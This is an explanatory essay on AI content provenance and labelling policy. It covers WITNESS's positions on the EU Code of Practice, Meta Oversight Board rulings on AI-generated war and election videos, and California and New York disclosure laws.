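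A less detailed record would help protect her identity. Her audience needs to know that AI replaced one face, and rarely needs the program's name and version. Companies could record the operation and leave out the tool's name, at least until enough people used the tool. But investigators could then no longer tell which product had produced a misleading record, and the oversight body that WITNESS wants would find it harder to decide whose certificate to revoke.

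### Mandatory provenance and the right to remain unverified

In late July 2026, after the final Code had left fuller provenance records optional, WITNESS (2026) called mandatory provenance its "clearest priority" for the next version. Earlier that month, WITNESS had warned in its surveillance report that such mandates could do harm. Techdirt quotes a passage about "a well-intentioned regulator" who requires C2PA credentials without understanding the consequences. WITNESS considered this a more likely near-term risk than deliberate abuse. The report also says that, without any change to the standard, a government could make journalists register before their work could receive credentials.

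The two positions are compatible if the mandate applies only to AI systems and system data, and the law keeps personal data out by default. WITNESS asks for "clear privacy protections" alongside the mandate, but it also expects other countries to copy the Code. A government could copy the duty to record provenance, drop the privacy clause and add a duty to identify the creator. Companies would already have built much of the technology to comply. WITNESS's warning is a reason to put the privacy rules and independent oversight in place before making provenance mandatory.

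In the same July statement, WITNESS wrote that the "right to remain unverified matters as much as the ability to verify". This fits Gregory's 2023 position that provenance should be optional for content made without AI. But a legal right to publish without credentials would be of little use if platforms hid such content or audiences distrusted it. Paquin can imagine platforms giving priority to files with a verified origin, much as trust on the web shifted towards encrypted sites. C2PA said in 2024 that it did not expect widely used social media platforms to require credentials. Even without a requirement, ranking content without credentials lower would put nearly the same pressure on the people who post it.

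## Labelling content and preserving its history on platforms

Social media platforms decide how much of a file's history their users see. WITNESS wants them to show how people and AI tools made the file, and to keep that history attached when someone edits or reposts the file.

### Why "made by AI" is not enough

The photograph of the beating is part camera image and part AI, so a label that offers only "made by AI" or "made by a human" cannot describe it accurately. WITNESS's *Submission to the Oversight Board* (2025), addressed to the independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, describes years of advising companies on "moving beyond binary labels" towards information about how content was made. WITNESS compares this information to a recipe, which for this photograph would be a camera image in which AI replaced one region.

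Even a complete record of how a video was made cannot settle whether the event it shows happened. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, Israel's foreign minister shared a video of an attack on Evin Prison in Tehran. According to the Oversight Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026), forensic analysts later judged the video likely to be AI-generated, although an attack on the prison had happened. With an accurate label, viewers would have known that the video was synthetic, but they would still have needed reporters to learn of the attack.

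### Two designs for a European icon

The European drafters planned a common EU icon for AI content, with interim labels until it was ready. In its April 2026 comments, WITNESS described two coherent designs and urged the drafters to commit to one.

Under the neutral design, every marked file has the same icon. A user who taps it sees the provenance data that the AI provider recorded, and the platform gives no verdict. Platforms could introduce this design immediately, without agreeing on categories. WITNESS concedes that this design leaves users to interpret the data, and that a clear signal up front would probably have more effect than expecting people to look for details.

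Under the categorical design, the platform reads the same data and displays "AI-generated" or "AI-manipulated", or treats the content as out of scope. Users understand this at a glance, but companies need shared rules for sorting content, which WITNESS calls a technically and normatively complex task. Without shared rules, one platform might label the photograph of the beating AI-manipulated because of the face, another might label it AI-generated because it found a watermark, and a third might leave it unlabelled because the change was small. Under the second draft of the Code, companies would label content by category, but the draft had dropped the taxonomy behind the categories. WITNESS called this "the worst of both worlds".

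WITNESS did not formally choose between the designs, but it insisted that users be able to open any icon and find more context, which the neutral design provides by definition. A category that opens into the full record would be easier to read, though it would still need the shared rules. With either design, a user who taps the icon learns nothing new if the provider recorded only that AI was involved.

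### Why satire should carry a label too

WITNESS opposes exempting creative work, including satire, from disclosure. Its main argument is that if the law exempts satire, whoever enforces it has to decide what counts as satire, and people who deceive others can say they were joking. A generic icon, such as an "i" for information, makes a universal rule easier to accept because it doesn't imply that the maker did anything wrong.

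WITNESS accepts that a notice can spoil a joke, and it supports unobtrusive placement. The second draft of the Code suggested putting notices at a gallery's entrance or on tickets, and WITNESS asked only that audiences still be able to notice them. Satirists can also object that a viewer who needs a notice has missed the point anyway. WITNESS replies that a joke can be obvious in one place and confusing in another. A clip may move from a comedian's channel to a messaging group, and viewers differ in age, language and familiarity with the medium. WITNESS therefore wants multi-layered marking for satire too, with only a light notice shown to the audience.

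This is a reasonable compromise for a film or a comedy programme, but for an anonymous satirist in a repressive country, any compulsory record is a risk, even one without personal data.

### What patchy labels do to trust

WITNESS also warned the drafters that inconsistent labelling creates "a systematic bias in favor of labeled content" and affects how audiences judge unlabelled content, but it cited no experiment for this. Josh Becker, the state senator behind California's AI transparency law, has roughly the opposite concern. In a statement printed in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026), he wrote that visible labels can imply that unlabelled content is authentic and labelled content is suspect.

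Both effects are possible, because they involve different kinds of label. Suppose 100 videos of a war are circulating. Sixty are real, 30 are AI-made by people who don't mean to deceive, and 10 are deliberate AI fakes. The honest AI users label 27 of their 30 videos, and the deceivers label none. That leaves 73 unlabelled videos, of which 13 are AI-made. The chance that an unlabelled video is AI-made has fallen from 40% to about 18%, so viewers have some reason to trust it more. But the chance that it is a deliberate fake has risen from 10% to about 14%, because the videos that were labelled were mostly harmless.

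Now suppose that half of the real videos also carry a credential showing that they came from a camera. That leaves 43 videos with no label of any kind, of which 13, or about 30%, are AI-made. An activist whose real footage has no credential now faces more suspicion than before. Credentials on genuine content create this bias, which WITNESS fears, whereas labelling only AI content makes unlabelled videos less suspect. The calculation shows what careful viewers should infer, but experiments are needed to measure how strongly real viewers react. A platform should run them before it makes either kind of label prominent.

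### The Haifa video

The Oversight Board's decision of 10 March 2026 dealt with deliberate fakes posted without labels. On 15 June 2025, a Facebook page with 161,000 followers that called itself a news source posted a video of ruined buildings, with text presenting it as live footage of Haifa. The person who posted it was in the Philippines. The news agency AFP had identified a very similar video from TikTok as AI-generated. The Facebook post got more than 700,000 views.

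According to the Oversight Board, six users reported the post nine times, but Meta's automated systems did not prioritise it for human review. A misinformation classifier sent it to outside fact-checkers on the day it appeared, but they never got to it. Meta did not label the post either. The company has three labels for manipulated media. It adds "AI Info" automatically only to still images whose metadata indicates AI, and relies on the person posting to disclose AI use in video and audio. "High Risk" is for digitally altered content that is particularly likely to deceive the public on an important matter, and "High Risk AI" is for such content when there are reliable signs of AI. Only Meta's in-house policy teams can apply these two labels, after someone escalates the case. Nobody escalated this post until the Board took it up, and Meta then considered it too late for a label to matter.

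The Board ruled that Meta should have applied the "High Risk AI" label. It did not think the video likely enough to cause imminent violence to justify removal. Its reasoning shows the weakness of self-disclosure, because a page posing as a news outlet was not going to admit to using AI. The label would also have had a modest effect, since Meta does not reduce the reach of labelled posts, although people who try to reshare one may see a warning. Some Board members therefore wanted Meta to also demote such content or stop recommending it.

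The Board made seven recommendations. The closest to WITNESS's position is that Meta should show users Content Credentials wherever they are available, instead of keeping them in internal systems. The Board also told Meta to attach credentials and invisible watermarks to everything its own AI tools produce, after a study found that only some of their output had them. Neither measure would necessarily have caught the Haifa video, which apparently came from outside Meta and may have had no marks. The Board recommended better detection tools and far more frequent use of the high-risk labels for such material.

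The Board cited WITNESS's submission on how internet blackouts during the war left a lack of information that deceptive AI content filled. The Board can overrule Meta on a single post, but its policy recommendations are not binding. On the day of the decision, Mahsa Alimardani, who works on technology threats at WITNESS, said Meta's response would determine whether the ruling had any real impact.

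Meta responded on 8 May. Khaled Mansour, the Board's co-chair and so a party to the dispute, summarised the response in *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content*. Meta declined to create a separate set of rules for AI content. The Board had also recommended that Meta act on dangerous misinformation without waiting for outside partners, and Meta said its existing crisis procedures already covered this. It described three more recommendations as partly implemented, and said it was exploring stronger credentials, watermarks and detection tools. It was still assessing whether it could use the high-risk labels more often and publish its penalties for people who fail to disclose AI use. Mansour noted that some earlier recommendations had stayed under assessment for more than two years. By Alimardani's test, the ruling had achieved little by May, because Meta had still not promised to make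 more use of the label that the Board said it should have applied.

### The Hungarian election video

A day before Meta's response, WITNESS commented on another Facebook case. An eight-second video, apparently AI-generated, seemed to show the Hungarian politician Péter Magyar complaining about robocalls in campaigns. It was posted in November 2025, when Magyar led the opposition. He has since become prime minister. WITNESS said the video was part of a wider campaign that used AI content to play on voters' fears about Russia's war in Ukraine.

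The Board stopped reviewing the case after the video came down, so it never ruled. That is a loss, because the case was harder than the Haifa one. A fake video of a politician grumbling about robocalls is a small lie, and Meta could have argued that it did not create a "particularly high risk" of deceiving the public on an important matter. But many such clips could still change how voters see a candidate. If Meta could identify AI-made videos, putting a neutral icon on all of them would avoid the argument about risk.

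### What happens when someone crops a picture

Ordinary editing can remove even accurate labels. WITNESS (2026) raised this problem in a letter to Becker on 17 August about SB 1000, a bill to amend the California AI Transparency Act. The Act requires AI providers to put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio that their systems create or alter. SB 1000 exempts minor modifications, such as cropping, resizing and converting a file, from the requirement to add a new disclosure. WITNESS pointed out that the bill did not address what should happen to a disclosure already in the file.

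A picture's manifest contains a hash of the picture. If someone crops the picture, its hash changes, so a checker that compares the cropped version with the original manifest reports a mismatch, just as it would if the police press officer had painted out the baton. A cropping tool that supports Content Credentials can repair the record by writing and signing a new manifest. This contains the cropped picture's hash, states that the tool cropped the picture, and includes the original manifest as an ingredient.

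A checker can now confirm that P′ matches M₂ and that the signature on M₁ is still valid. Without the original picture, it cannot recompute H(P), so it has to trust the M₂ signer's claim that P′ is only a crop of P. This preserves the history as a chain of signed links, and the checker has to rely on the honesty of each signer.

WITNESS proposed that when a provider's AI system makes a minor change to marked content, it should, where technically feasible, generate an updated disclosure linked to the old one. A second amendment would have extended this requirement to systems that the provider licenses to others. The bill became law on 30 September without either amendment (CalMatters, 2026). An AI system can therefore crop a picture and return it with a broken credential, and the law does not expressly require a new one.

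The omission matters less than the letter suggests. WITNESS argued that requiring a disclosure to survive a crop unchanged "asks for something the technology cannot do". That is true of signed metadata, but an invisible watermark can survive cropping, and the law allows a disclosure to work through a link to a permanent website. The proposed duty would also have missed many of the breaks that concern WITNESS. When WITNESS reviewed manifests on major platforms, it found that edits that broke the credential without replacing it were among the most common causes of loss. The amendments covered AI systems, not a platform's own processing. California's rules for large platforms start in 2027 and, according to WITNESS, cover only knowing removal.

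### The dispute over cancelling licences

WITNESS disagreed with the Open Source Coalition, made up of GitHub, Mozilla, Hugging Face and Black Forest Labs, over what a provider should do when someone modifies its AI system to remove the disclosures. At the time, the bill required the provider to cancel that person's licence, which the coalition said was incompatible with open-source licensing. Open-source licences normally let anyone modify software for any purpose, so a developer who must cancel a licence over one kind of modification cannot fully offer that freedom.

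WITNESS relied on a reply from the Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit that defends free-software licences. The Conservancy argued that none of the AI systems the bill would cover are truly open source today, and that existing licences can accommodate duties like those in the bill. It also noted that the GPL, a widely used free-software licence, ends automatically for people who violate it. WITNESS also argued that once a system has left the provider's control, cancelling the licence is the only way to stop a licensee from running it without marks.

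Licence cancellation is familiar from the GPL, but that does not fully resolve the coalition's objection. The GPL's conditions exist largely to preserve the freedom to modify software, whereas California's would restrict a modification. The claim that no open-source system is affected is also bold, because the bill had dropped its threshold of one million monthly users and so applied to small projects too. WITNESS's practical argument is stronger, though cancelling a licence does not delete a downloaded model, and a provider cannot cancel the licence of someone it cannot identify.

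Under the final law, a provider that knows an identifiable licensee has broken the rules has 72 hours to either cancel the licence or notify the licensee. A licensee that receives a notice has 96 hours to restore the disclosures or stop using the system, and to report back. If it does neither, the provider must tell the state's attorney general. Providers do not have to monitor licensees. WITNESS had asked the legislature to keep the cancellation provision as drafted, but the legislature changed it. However, the law now puts a duty directly on the licensee, with the state as the final enforcer, which may deter a business more than losing a licence from a private company would. The law does little about people who download a model anonymously.

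### Personal data in California and New York

SB 1000 also removed the term "personal provenance data" from California's law, which had barred providers' detection tools from displaying such data. The term covered personal information in a provenance record and unique details of a device or service that someone could reasonably link to a user. The new law instead bars the tools from displaying a person's "personal information", as California's consumer privacy law defines it, unless that person has expressly consented after a notice. The notice must warn that nobody can retract the information from copies already in circulation.

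The change appears to weaken little, because the consumer privacy law's definition is broad enough to include identifiers that someone could reasonably link to a person. Dropping the old term also removed its exception for information inside a digital signature. The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), describes broader limits on what providers may do with personal information from the tool's users or the files they check. Providers also may not demand more personal information for access than the law strictly requires. Google's portal opened a week later and makes everyone log in, which may test that rule.

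The larger weakness remains. These rules govern what a provider's tool displays and what the provider keeps, while WITNESS wants personal data left out of the file itself. If the documentary filmmaker's name is in her manifest, anyone can read it with other software. The law also requires each disclosure to include the AI system's name and version, the time and a unique identifier. Its definition of system provenance data excludes anything that someone could reasonably associate with a particular user, which is a better test than WITNESS's list of data types. But the name of a rarely used tool could point to a particular user, and the law would still require it.

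On 11 November 2026, WITNESS reported that it had worked with policymakers in New York and California to strengthen rules on provenance, AI disclosure and personal data. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, had proposed in January that AI providers tag their content and that major platforms preserve the tags, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hochul Pushes Tags on AI Content, No Political Deepfakes in NY* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Stop Deepfakes Act* (2025), a separate bill, is closer to WITNESS's position than California's law is. It excludes personal information and linkable device details from the definition of provenance data unless the user chooses to include them. The bill won 60 votes in the state Senate, according to O'Donnell Solutions' *2026 End-of-Session Legislative Summary* (2026).

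In the version with that privacy clause, providers must also record, where feasible, which portions of a file AI generated, and large platforms must show this to users. People who see the photograph of the beating would then learn that only the face was synthetic. Platforms may not delete provenance data while the content stays online, unless the law requires them to. This protects the history, but someone who chose to include a name and later regretted it might have to take down the whole post.

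### The verdict on the final European Code

WITNESS called the final Code "real progress" in July 2026. It welcomed multi-layered marking, free detection tools that respect privacy, and the requirement that marking systems be reliable and work together. Its main complaint was that the Code requires only a "made by AI" flag and merely encourages the fuller record. A company can therefore comply even if opening its icon shows almost no information. This undermines the neutral design more than the categorical one.

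The Code also encourages but does not require marking for open-weight models, public education about labels, and showing provenance to users. WITNESS found its provisions on public reporting and independent oversight weak. In April it had asked for public summaries of companies' compliance and test results, arguing that companies gain a legal advantage from signing and owe the public something in return. Without such reports, outsiders will struggle to tell whether a missing label is a one-off mistake or part of a pattern. WITNESS also warned that the exemptions for satire and for editorially reviewed text could become loopholes. The Commission has promised to review the Code at least every two years, so WITNESS can raise these points again.

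Some harms would remain even if every label worked. WITNESS's main example is sexual imagery made of someone without their consent, which is often shared privately, where the Code's labelling duties do not apply. Such an image harms the person in it even when viewers know it is fake. In June 2026 the Oversight Board overturned Meta's decision to leave an AI-generated sexualised video of a woman on Instagram with only an age restriction. WITNESS had argued that consent was the central issue. For such cases it looks to the EU's Digital Services Act and its directive on violence against women, which provide ways to get illegal material removed and seek redress. It also wants safeguards on removal, because a platform that deletes too readily may take down satire, journalism and the footage of abuses that WITNESS exists to protect.
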